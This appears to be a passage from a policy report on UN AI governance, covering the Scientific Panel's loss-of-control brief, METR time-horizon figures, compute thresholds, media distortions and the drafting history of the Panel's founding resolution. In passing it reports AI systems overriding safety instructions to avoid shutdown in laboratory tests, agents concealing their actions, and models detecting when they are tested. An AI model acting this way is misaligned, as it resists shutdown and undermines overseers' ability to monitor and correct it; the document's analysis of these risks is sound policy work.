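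One sentence in the Panel's press release is very hard to translate because some languages use the same word for "safety" and "security". The Panel said that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security", and not only of how companies govern themselves. In English, this means that a subject for engineers may be turning into one for the UN's system of joint action against threats to peace. A Spanish translator would normally use *seguridad* for both words, which makes the change much less visible. Chinese also uses one word for both, and that word is part of the Security Council's name.

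Misunderstandings can also arise in the opposite direction. China's ambassador told the Council in September that AI development and *ānquán*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", deserved equal weight, as etnet reported. Delegates who hear "safety" from the interpreter may think of testing and accidents, while "security" may suggest state control or the military, which the Panel's mandate excludes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal more attention to crime and national security, but a Chinese reader could easily miss the change.

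Nuclear diplomats solved a similar problem by agreeing on separate terms. In Chinese, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses *ānquán* for nuclear safety and *ānbǎo* for nuclear security. AI negotiators have no equally settled pair. Until they do, a drafter can describe the harm itself, such as "unintended behaviour by AI systems" or "deliberate attacks on AI systems". These phrases are longer, but translators are less likely to confuse them. They also make it easier to describe the summer's incident, which was both a safety failure at one company and a security breach at another.

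### Explaining a measurement

The Panel's July claim that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling every four to seven months is based on a measure called the 50% time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earn extra for speed or success, and METR takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts only. Models then try each task about eight times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

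In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 14 hours 30 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the task length was 1 hour 3 minutes. The curve through those two points falls slowly, with no sharp drop at 14.5 hours. It implies a success rate of about 58% on tasks that take a person eight hours and about 40% on tasks that take thirty.

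The estimate is also imprecise. The test set has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or longer, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The choice of tasks alone often makes a result uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). For Opus 4.6 that would mean anything from about 7 to 29 hours, before allowing for other sources of error. An expert could express all this in at least three ways:

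- **Technical:** "Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated 50% time horizon of 14.5 hours on METR's software tasks, uncertain by at least a factor of two either way."
- **Accurate, for a delegate:** "Researchers estimated in February that a leading AI model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two working days, though the true figure could be one day or four."
- **Misleading:** "AI can now work unsupervised for two days."

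The error is hard to spot because the misleading sentence uses nearly the same number. The two days are how long a person would take to do the work, and the model may need far less or far more time. The sentence also omits the success rate, although requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the figure by a factor of almost 14. Finally, it presents a result about software tasks as one about work in general. A delegate with room for only two qualifications should keep the success rate and the kind of task.

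News reports on the Panel's July findings dropped or blurred some of these details. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), a UN News story, said AI agents "will soon complete tasks" that take programmers days or weeks, but gave no success rate. Le Poidevin wrote for Reuters that "task complexity" was doubling. Length and complexity are different, since a long task can be simple.

The February figure is itself out of date. If the horizon kept doubling every four to seven months, the best models would have reached roughly 37 to 75 hours by early December. METR reported in its March analysis that none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, so that test set could not have confirmed a horizon in this range. A delegate should therefore give the month along with the number.

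### Training compute as a threshold

Lawmakers who want to decide which AI models a rule covers have often chosen a different number, training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while a developer trains a model. For a language model, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside an AI model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is just above 10²⁵, the threshold at which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act. The threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI is 10²⁶.

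Compute appeals to drafters because it is a single number that means the same in every language. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the company's chips and electricity use. Negotiators don't first have to agree on a test for dangerous behaviour. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, so fewer governments have a reason to object.

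Training compute is much worse as a measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If they halved the requirement in a year, a model that needed 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would need only 6 × 10²⁴ and would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ without being any safer. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason, neither of which adds to its training compute. A small model specialised in biology could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements.

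Compute is an especially poor guide to how much damage an agent can do, because that depends on the passwords, networks and other agents it can reach, and two companies may give the same model very different access. The Panel said in its September press release that the challenge for governance was moving from models to agents, which is a good reason not to rely on a property of the model alone.

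In response to the brief, Guterres noted a call to explore an international institution that could, among other things, convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", dpa-AFX reported. A capability threshold is closer to the actual danger, but governments would have to agree on how to test whether a model has crossed it, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

Compute thresholds are best used to decide which models deserve a closer look. A workable rule is that developers should report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though a hurried reader could wrongly take this to imply that models below the threshold are safe. Governments would also need a way to update the number. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold and designate models that fall below it, whereas changing a figure in a General Assembly resolution would mean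 negotiating another resolution.

### Stating uncertainty

The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It separated what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do, and noted that stopping these agents did not demonstrate that people would keep control of better ones. A delegate can defend that statement without a forecast because it is about the limits of the evidence. The Panel added that its uncertainty was not evidence that the systems would stay controllable, so governments that would rather wait cannot cite that uncertainty as a sign that the risk is small.

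Climate scientists use more exact terms. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes how the IPCC ties standard terms to fixed ranges of likelihood, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The Panel's brief doesn't attach a probability to its main risk. Bommasani, writing before the Panel existed, knew of no established process for reaching scientific consensus on AI policy.

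In AI texts, "may" has to cover several different situations. The 2025 International AI Safety Report found that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but worth attention because the harm would be so severe, according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. "AI may escape human control" is compatible with all three views. A minister learns considerably more from "Experts disagree about how likely this is, but many consider it serious enough to prepare for."

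"Can" is weaker still. The United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception* warns that deception by AI "can result in the loss of control" of AI systems, which would be true even if the chance were one in a million. Governments can easily accept the word because it commits them to so little. An expert who wants the text to convey a real level of concern therefore has to offer more specific wording.

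### What the press release and the newspapers changed

The press release kept most of the brief's caution. It even said that the "default interpretation" of the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. But it left out the phrase "one possible route" to loss of control, which appears on the brief's official page. It also didn't say plainly that the brief made no recommendations, though a standard paragraph at the end called the Panel's annual reports non-prescriptive. And it said that, "in simple terms", the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling".

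Reporters focused on that word. The larger changes appeared in Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026) and Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

| The Panel's wording | The published version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security | It "must no longer be treated merely as a corporate governance issue" (Hindustan Times) | A suggestion became an instruction |
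| The "traditional model of safeguarding" is unravelling | "AI safety" is unravelling (The News International) | One approach became the whole field |
| The same sentence | "Current firewalls" are unravelling (Global Issues) | A general approach became one kind of network protection |
| Practices from other industries are options | The Panel "calls for stronger safeguards" (Global Issues) | An option became a demand |

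The first change matters most in a negotiation because a delegate who relied on Hindustan Times could tell colleagues that the Panel had instructed governments to treat AI as a security matter. A sceptical government could then accuse the Panel of exceeding its mandate. The last two changes came from the UN's own news service, whose story Global Issues had republished, so delegates could not assume that a UN source kept the Panel's wording.

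Reporters did preserve some qualifications. The News International ran an alarming headline but mentioned the neglected cybersecurity practices in its third paragraph. In July, Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, had noted that the cases in which AI systems overrode safety instructions to avoid shutdown came from "controlled laboratory settings". Readers who stopped at the headline would have missed these details, and a busy mission's morning press summary may contain little more than headlines.

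### Comparisons with nuclear technology and aviation

According to its official page, the brief reviews approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. In the press release, Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, listed aviation, medicine and cybersecurity instead. The change may have been accidental, but it removed nuclear power, the comparison most likely to start an argument. Bengio has pointed to the management of nuclear risks in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

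People who compare AI with nuclear technology are right that a failure in one country can harm others, and that governments may need to verify claims by people with reasons to hide problems. The IAEA shows that rival states can accept some inspection. Nuclear engineers also plan for several safeguards failing at once, which happened in the summer's incident.

The comparison between AI and nuclear material works badly for inspection. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, but anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them in minutes. Advanced chips are a closer match because they are scarce and few companies make them, but hospitals and film studios also use them. Delegates also often confuse the rules for nuclear power stations, which aim to prevent accidents, with arms control, which limits what states may possess. A diplomat who hears "nuclear" may think of bombs and deterrence when the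 expert meant reactor safety.

Aviation is a less frightening comparison and in some ways a more practical one. Investigators study crashes to prevent more of them, and international rules keep that work separate from assigning blame. Airlines and pilots also report near misses, so other airlines can learn from them and protect their own passengers. The Panel found a similar need in AI, where no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

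An aircraft type stays in service for decades, so investigators have time to learn its faults, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. A crash is also obvious, but an AI agent may conceal what it has done. Lu acknowledged that established practices "may not be enough" as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. Aviation became safe partly by learning from many fatal accidents, each of which harmed only the people on board and nearby. Someone who fears a single irreversible AI disaster can reasonably reply that governments couldn't learn from it afterwards.

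The political incentives also differ. Airlines need permission to land abroad, so states have a strong reason to recognise one another's safety standards. AI companies can often serve foreign customers over the internet without comparable approval.

An expert can avoid most of these problems by comparing one practice at a time. An expert who says "AI companies could report near misses, as airlines do" gives delegates something definite to discuss. If the expert says "AI needs its own IAEA" instead, delegates may spend the meeting on inspections, treaties and the history of the bomb.

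### Linking a finding to something governments can do

The Panel may not prescribe policies, so its members described what other industries do and left governments to decide whether to copy it. One passage quoted by Common Dreams comes close to the limit: the incident "illustrates why several layers of safeguards need to be combined". Few governments would dispute this engineering advice, but it is still a recommendation. Lu went further in the press release, saying under her own name that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN News headline then presented her statement as a call by the Panel.

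A delegate who wants a draft paragraph has to take the remaining steps herself. Suppose she starts from the finding that no country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. She might infer that pooled reports would probably reveal more than separate ones, cite aviation as a working example of pooling, and propose text in which the Assembly "encourages Member States to share information on serious AI incidents". Each step is reasonable, but only the first is a finding of the Panel.

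If she skips the steps and says that "the science requires" a UN incident database, another delegate can easily object, because the Panel's finding doesn't establish that companies would report honestly, that the UN should run the database or that governments would act on what it contained. The opposite mistake is to use a phrase such as "recognises the importance of safe AI", which everybody can accept because it requires no action.

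The expert can help by marking which words in a proposed paragraph the evidence supports. The Panel's finding supports sharing reports across borders, but it does not show whether the deadline should be 72 hours or a week. Governments would have to settle that by asking what companies can manage and how fast a similar attack could spread.

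## How the resolution creating the Panel changed from draft to draft

Between January and August 2025, governments negotiated the resolution that created the Scientific Panel, and the UN published most of the drafts. Universities, business groups and campaigners sent proposals, many of which are also public. Anyone can therefore compare what outsiders asked for with what governments agreed, which is rarely possible with a UN text on AI.

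### Where the idea came from

In 2023 Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, to recommend how the UN should help govern the technology. The group's final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), proposed an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue on AI governance, a standards exchange, a capacity development network, a global fund and a data framework. The panel was to publish an annual report and quarterly research digests, according to *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue* (2025), a submission from two civil society groups, ECNL and Global Partners Digital. The advisers compared the link between the panel and the dialogue to that between the IPCC and the UN's climate conferences.

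On 22 September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology annexed to the Pact for the Future. They committed to a multidisciplinary panel to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, and to a Global Dialogue on AI governance involving governments and "all relevant stakeholders". Both commitments cover only non-military AI. Governments also promised to help developing countries build AI skills and computing capacity, and asked the Secretary-General for financing options that took account of the advisers' proposed fund.

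The final report can hardly have persuaded governments to accept a panel, because it appeared in the same month as the Compact, whose first draft already included a panel in April. The advisers' interim report of December 2023 came early enough to have influenced that draft, but the idea of a panel was older than the Advisory Body. In 2018 Canada and France announced an international panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, and this panel became the Global Partnership on AI. Guterres had planned an advisory body on AI since his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025).

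The advisers took up an idea that at least two governments had already backed, so they fail the test that no government was asking for the same thing. They probably helped move the idea into the UN, where every country has a vote. The Compact's reference to their fund shows that its negotiators knew the advisers' work.

The Compact left governments to settle the difficult questions: how many experts the Panel would have, who would choose them, what governments could do about its work, and whether the Dialogue would lead to an agreed text.

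### Seven versions in six months

The co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, began with an outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced the zero draft's operative paragraphs next to its own comments. This section takes the contents of Rev1 from *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) by CADE, a project that helps civil society groups take part in digital policy. The UN General Assembly published the later versions.

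| Version (2025) | Size and selection of the Panel | "Plenary on AI" | Military AI | Follow-up text on AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | No size; open nominations, overseen by a selection committee | None | Not mentioned | None; "non-binding outputs" |
| Zero draft, 19 March | 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General, 40 elected by the Assembly | None | Not in the operative paragraphs | None; co-chairs' summary |
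| Rev1, 15 May | 40, appointed by a 20-member committee | New body under the Assembly, meeting twice a year | No exclusion in CADE's summary | Declaration adopted by the Assembly |
| Rev2, 4 June | 40, listed by the Secretary-General and appointed by the Assembly | Removed | Preamble describes the Compact as non-military | "Substantive chapter" in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| Rev3, 24 June | As Rev2, with at most two per nationality | None | Resolution does not touch military AI | Assembly resolution before the 2027 review |
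| Rev4, 17 July | As Rev2, with at most two per employer or other affiliation; no mention of states' nominations | None | Work of the Panel and Dialogue also limited to non-military AI | Negotiated declaration, as an input to the review |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As Rev2, with at most two per nationality or affiliation; states' nominations restored | None | As Rev4 | Consultations to agree "common understandings" |

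The text also shrank from 23 operative paragraphs in the zero draft to 11 in Rev2 and 12 in the adopted resolution. Oweke recounts that governments could not agree on fuller rules. The co-facilitators therefore deleted paragraphs, and some outside proposals lapsed simply because they applied to the deleted text.

The talks ran longer than the co-facilitators intended. When Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent out Rev2 on 4 June, they told missions that they planned to start a silence procedure shortly after a single meeting on 11 June. They needed two more revisions before they put Rev4 under silence in July. The adopted text differs from Rev4 on several points, so at least one government almost certainly objected. The United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), dated 19 August, comes with a file named "rev5" from the start of that month. The Assembly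 adopted the resolution without a vote a week after the letter.

### The bargaining over independence

Developing countries negotiated as the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 members. Iraq delivered the bloc's statements and Kenya represented it in the talks. At the first consultation, on 17 January, the bloc asked for the Dialogue to have a "strong intergovernmental foundation". On 19 February the Group of 77 (2025) said it wanted the Panel to be organised like the IPCC, with a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, and working groups staffed by independent scientists. A month later, the bloc argued that a panel needed political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility, and that this required defined roles for both governments and experts.

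The richer states' case against any such link is less well documented, and the main account comes from Oweke, who was negotiating against them. Oweke also describes the developing countries as asking for a "tenuous link" for administrative and governance guidance and a larger role in nominations, which is less than a full plenary of governments. The bloc may have reduced its demands during the talks, or Oweke may be describing its final position.

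The selection committee in the elements paper was the first provision to be dropped. On 14 March the Group of 77 said that it "strongly rejects" such a committee, since member states would elect the bureau and published criteria would govern the choice of scientists. Five days later, the co-facilitators left the committee out of the zero draft and split the Panel in two. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 to oversee all the Panel's work, and the Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, which would only "contribute" to it. Governments would therefore have elected 40 of the 60 members, but only to the less powerful committee, and no government would have had a seat of its own.

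In Rev1 the co-facilitators moved towards the developing countries' position. They merged the two committees into one panel of 40 and added the Plenary on AI, a subsidiary body of the General Assembly. The Plenary would discuss the Panel's work, provide input and decide when and where the next Dialogue took place. A 20-member Independent Appointment Committee, half elected by the Plenary and half appointed by the Secretary-General, would choose the Panel's members. According to CADE, the Plenary's functions did not include approving reports, so it would have been considerably weaker than the IPCC's plenary.

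The proposed Plenary stayed in the draft resolution for 20 days. Governments discussed Rev1 three times in late May, and on 4 June the co-facilitators issued Rev2, which left the Plenary out. They explained that they had worked from member states' edits and from "bridging proposals" on points where governments disagreed. Rev2 left only a yearly exchange between the Panel and the existing plenary of the Assembly. It also dropped the Appointment Committee, which could hardly have worked without the Plenary, since the Plenary was supposed to elect half of its members.

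Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported that by mid-June the Group of 77 had said it could not support the draft. Rev3, which came a week after that article, restored some of what the bloc had lost. The Panel would now update the Assembly up to twice a year, as often as under the abandoned Plenary. The item on "capacity gaps" in the Dialogue's list of topics grew from two words to 41, with wording from the Compact about computing and skills in developing countries. A new paragraph linked the Panel and the Dialogue to the UN's work on capacity-building. The bloc had asked in March for "full transparency" about funding, and the co-facilitators added that voluntary contributions should be public "in the interest of full transparency".

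The wording on nominations took longest to settle. In Rev2 and Rev3, the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to candidates put forward by member states. Rev4 replaced that phrase with a reference to candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, but the phrase was back in the resolution the UN General Assembly adopted. It isn't certain which government insisted on it, but the Group of 77 named "meaningful participation in nomination processes" as one of its core priorities on the day of adoption.

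The bloc's 134 members make up nearly 70% of the Assembly, so they could have outvoted everyone else if they had stayed united. The bloc probably held back because a panel imposed on the countries with the largest AI industries would have struggled to get evidence and money from them. It also had other aims, and it gained more for developing countries' capacity than for governments' control of the Panel. Richer states kept governments out of the Panel's drafting, but had to accept regular exchanges with the Assembly and a vote by governments on the Panel's members.

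### What outside experts asked for

Organisations that missed the UN's February submission period, or had more to say, could still write to the co-facilitators after the zero draft came out.

In February, a group of AI researchers at Umeå University in Sweden responded with *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025). It proposed a Panel of 35 to 50 experts, with flexible working groups, annual reports and rapid briefings on urgent developments. It also proposed that the Panel audit safety frameworks and act as an "AI Accountability Board" to resolve disputes over matters such as algorithmic discrimination and privacy. The same month, ECNL and Global Partners Digital asked for 50 to 100 members, an independent nomination committee and a ban on members funded directly by industry.

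The Oxford proposal for a council of 40 governments came later, on 28 April, in response to the zero draft. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested that the Secretary-General draw up a slate of experts for the council to approve. The council could also have changed the Panel's report by a two-thirds majority, and any government on it could have added a dissenting footnote. One of four permanent working groups would have covered AI capabilities and risks, including loss of control.

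Business had narrower concerns. In its comments on the zero draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) wanted the Panel to summarise existing knowledge and do no new research. It also wanted the Panel to be open to scientists from companies and to pay attention to intellectual property.

The table pairs each of five changes in the drafts with the outside proposal that most resembles it. One of the proposals is ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), a letter that seven organisations and three individuals sent to both co-facilitators.

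| Change | Closest proposal | Timing | Wording | Access | No prior demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection committee, in the elements paper | ECNL and Global Partners Digital | Pass | Fairly close | Pass | Unclear |
| One panel of 40, in Rev1 | Dignum and colleagues | Pass | Weak | Pass | Unclear |
| Continuing disclosure of interests, by Rev2 | ARTICLE 19 | Pass | Close | Pass | Unclear |
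| Secretary-General's list, appointed by governments, in Rev2 | Morse and colleagues | Pass | Partial | Unclear | Doubtful |
| "Existing research" as the Panel's material, in Rev1 | ICC | Pass | Close | Probable | Fail |

The rule on disclosing interests is the best evidence of outside influence on the text. Under the zero draft, candidates would have declared their interests only when nominated. On 4 April, two days after a meeting with the co-facilitators, the ARTICLE 19 letter asked them to make disclosure "an ongoing requirement". Two of its signatories, ECNL and Global Partners Digital, had already asked in February for checks throughout members' terms. By Rev2 the text covered disclosure "on an ongoing basis". None of the Group of 77's published statements from January to March contains this request, though another government may have made it during the negotiations. The campaigners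 may well have supplied the detail, but governments needed little persuading, because ongoing disclosure is an ordinary rule for expert bodies and they already agreed that large technology companies should not control the Panel. Even so, the co-facilitators did not make disclosure compulsory until Rev3.

Negotiators twice dropped a selection committee that experts had proposed and the Group of 77 disliked. ECNL and Global Partners Digital had asked for a public call for applications and an independent committee to oversee the choice of members. Dignum and colleagues had suggested an ethics committee with a similar job. A week after submissions closed, the co-facilitators put "an open nomination process overseen by a selection committee" into the elements paper. The Group of 77 blocked that version. Rev1 brought the committee back in a form more acceptable to the bloc, with governments electing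 half its members. Three weeks later the committee was removed again, but the open call remained.

The number 40 probably came from the zero draft, in which the Assembly was to divide the Advisory Committee's 40 seats equally among the UN's five regional groups, eight to each. When the co-facilitators merged the two committees, they kept the number from the larger one. The number also falls within the Umeå researchers' range of 35 to 50, but so do fifteen others, so the match is weak evidence that the researchers influenced the choice.

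The co-facilitators could also have arrived at the Secretary-General's list without outside help. The zero draft already had the Secretary-General choose some experts and the Assembly choose others. Letting the Secretary-General propose and the Assembly approve is the obvious compromise for co-facilitators looking for "bridging proposals". Morse and colleagues had proposed something close to this five weeks before Rev2, but the Oxford plan depended on a council of governments, which the adopted text lacks.

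ICC got the limit it wanted on the Panel's work, but there is no sign that it brought this about. The zero draft had the Panel "undertaking analysis". ICC asked for a clear limit to existing knowledge, and in Rev1 the Panel was "synthesising and analysing existing research". But the Group of 77, which represents developing countries, had also spoken of "synthesizing existing research" in February, while asking that the Panel be able to commission studies as well. The bloc's phrase survived without its request for new studies.

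ICC has a slightly better claim to have influenced the text on the Dialogue. It objected to the zero draft's description of an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform", which might suggest separate meetings for governments and for everyone else, and recommended the Compact's phrase "governments and all relevant stakeholders". Rev1 included that phrase. ICC had followed the usual advice to offer wording that governments have already accepted, but this also makes it impossible to prove that the change came from ICC, since any delegation could have proposed the same phrase.

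Governments left out much of the rest. They created no accountability board and gave the Panel no power to audit anyone. They did not ask it to set benchmarks for AI systems or write guidance on human rights assessments, as ECNL and Global Partners Digital had proposed. The resolution also omits intellectual property and the four permanent working groups. Most of these ideas would have required money, authority over companies or states, or both. The Secretary-General had to support the Panel "within existing resources".

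Governments restricted industry's role in the Panel much less than campaigners wanted. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition that also submitted evidence, said the Panel should consult companies but exclude anyone backed by a company. Governments agreed to disclosure and, from Rev4, to a limit of two members with the same affiliation. Those rules allowed the Panel's four members from American technology companies to serve.

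### Civil society's complaints

The campaigners' complaints changed with the drafts. In April the signatories of the ARTICLE 19 letter were "deeply concerned" by a "government-centric approach", and feared that the elected Advisory Committee could weaken the experts' findings. They pointed out that human rights appeared only once in the zero draft. Because activists from developing countries faced risks in travelling to New York, they also asked for the Dialogue to move somewhere safer and more inclusive, such as Geneva.

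Some of what the letter asked for happened. Rev1 dropped the Advisory Committee, and governments launched the Dialogue in New York in September 2025 but held the first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The zero draft had already assigned the 2026 meeting to Geneva, and by June 2025 a panel was unlikely to be ready for a full Dialogue that September. The existing schedule and the lack of time explain the later date at least as well as the letter does.

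Another complaint was that the zero draft named three UN bodies to support the Panel (the digital technologies office, the ITU and UNESCO) but left out the human rights office. The co-facilitators deleted all three names in Rev2. In Rev3 they told the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, including its Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which allowed the human rights office to take part. Oweke gives a different reason for the change: governments did not want to hand the work to the digital technologies office. The campaigners benefited from a rivalry between UN agencies that had little to do with their argument.

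Global Partners Digital had liked Rev1, which included an Appointment Committee and a more open Dialogue. In June it called Rev2 a "clear regression" and complained that states would now run the selection. That was somewhat overstated, since anyone could still answer the open call and the Secretary-General would draw up the list. But the concern proved reasonable, because Rev2 and Rev3 required the Secretary-General to consider "nominations submitted by Member States and other nominations", while the resolution the UN General Assembly adopted mentions only the states' nominations.

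The organisation also criticised the exclusion of military AI, which it feared would extend to "dual-use" systems, those with both military and civilian uses, such as software that identifies people from camera footage. The exclusion widened over three drafts. In Rev2 a clause in the preamble only described the Compact as an agreement about "the non-military domain". In Rev3 the clause covered the resolution itself, which "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. In Rev4 it also covered "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue".

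The last change mattered most to the experts who later joined the Panel. Under the Rev3 wording, they could have argued that although the resolution was about civilian AI, it did not stop them from studying a civilian model that an army might use. The final wording makes that argument much harder, and in 2026 the Panel cited the resolution when it left military AI out of its preliminary report. None of the submissions described here asked for this limit. Governments could already take the phrase from the Compact and the American resolution of March 2024, and several prefer to discuss military AI elsewhere or not at all.

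### From a resolution to "common understandings"

Governments also had to decide whether the Dialogue should lead to a negotiated text. The Group of 77 wanted policy recommendations, shared frameworks and a "clear outcome". ICC opposed a negotiated text because it thought participants would spend their time on wording instead of exchanging experience. The ARTICLE 19 signatories, who usually criticize business, were also opposed. They did not want the Dialogue to become a place where states regulated AI through negotiated outcomes.

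The co-facilitators tried five formulas. In Rev1, the Assembly would have adopted a declaration on AI governance in connection with the Dialogue's New York meeting. Rev2 reduced this to a chapter on AI in the 2027 review of the Compact. After the Group of 77 refused to support that draft, the co-facilitators went to the other extreme in Rev3 and proposed a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance before the review. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes this proposal as contentious. Rev4 returned to a declaration, which governments would negotiate as an input to the review and outside organisations could endorse.

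In the adopted version, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue "will hold intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas". This wording replaced "negotiations" with "consultations" and dropped "declaration", so governments no longer had to produce any particular kind of document. They could record a common understanding in a page of bullet points, or report that they had not reached one.

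This is a standard diplomatic solution to a dispute over how far to commit. The Group of 77 could say it had secured an outcome, and governments that opposed a new text could say they had promised only to talk. No technical finding bears on the choice. ICC and the campaigners got the weaker follow-up they had asked for, but governments still kept the consultations for themselves. The co-chairs must, however, take into account "contributions from other stakeholders", words that were not in Rev4. This gives experts who want to influence the 2027 text a formal reason to write to the co-chairs.

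### Which changes came from expertise

Bargaining explains most of what changed after the zero draft. The co-facilitators added and removed the Plenary, the states' nominations and the follow-up text as they looked for something that developing and richer countries would both accept. They lengthened the passages on capacity-building to address the Group of 77's first priority. Each dispute was about power or money, and governments did not lack information that an expert could have supplied.

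Experts had more effect on the parts that governments hardly fought over. Continuing disclosure is the clearest example from 2025. An older and more important example is the Panel's freedom to publish short papers between annual reports. The Advisory Body had recommended quarterly research digests, and the Group of 77 presented the idea to the co-facilitators as a government demand when it asked for "quarterly thematic research digests" in its February statement. The resolution did not adopt the quarterly timetable, but from Rev1 onwards the Panel could issue "thematic briefs as it deems necessary". Someone who read only the 2025 submissions would credit the Group of 77 or the Umeå researchers, who had asked for rapid briefings, and miss the Advisory Body's role.

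Governments were less willing to keep technical detail. The Compact mentions assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities. The co-facilitators added AI's capabilities in the elements paper, along with "horizon scanning" and "early warnings" about fast-moving technologies. The zero draft no longer mentioned early warnings, and Rev1 no longer mentioned capabilities. The resolution does not mention loss of control, which the Oxford researchers wanted a working group to study. In Rev2 the co-facilitators inserted the word "non-prescriptive", which none of these submitters had asked for. It resembles the IPCC's long-standing formula, and it ruled out the policy recommendations that Dignum and colleagues had wanted from the Panel.

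The detail lost in drafting mattered less than the experts might have feared, because governments gave the Panel a mandate to assess "risks" without listing them and let it choose the subjects of its briefs. In September 2026 its members used that freedom to write about loss of control, which governments might well have refused to name in the resolution.

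## Whether the Panel's findings reached later UN texts

The Scientific Panel's preliminary report reached every government on 1 July 2026. In September the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue published their summary of that meeting, and in November the Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue. Both UN documents give far more weight to access to AI, which governments were demanding before the Panel had any members, than to whether people can control it.

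### The Global Dialogue and its summary

Delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Panel presented its report in plenary, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Other plenaries covered AI's opportunities and implications, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. The European Commission's speaker stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States took part only at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth.

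The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Governments did not negotiate the summary, so an expert who wanted a finding included had to convince only the two co-chairs. The Panel's brief on loss of control came out 13 days too late to affect the summary, but the preliminary report had already covered the subject.

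López and Tammsaar identified four "areas of emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reproduces. In short:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
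- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life cycle of AI.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, so governments and others need to cooperate, and the UN can bring every country together.

These points matter because the co-chairs presented them as common ground, and their successors will probably start from them. None mentions the Panel or loss of control. The point about divides takes up 47 of the roughly 170 words, and the point about AI's promise also ends with a call for capacity. "Risks" and "harms" appear once each, and "safety" does not appear.

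The absence of safety from the four points is striking, because the Dialogue spent a plenary on it. Guterres told the meeting that his priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD. Only capacity appears in the four points. The Panel's own findings are mostly absent too.

| The Panel's finding | Closest wording in the four points | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The AI divide comes from a lack of capacity to shape AI, not just a lack of access | "capacity, not access alone" | Kept |
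| The United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and China 15% | "persistent divides" in computing power | Softened, with no figures or countries |
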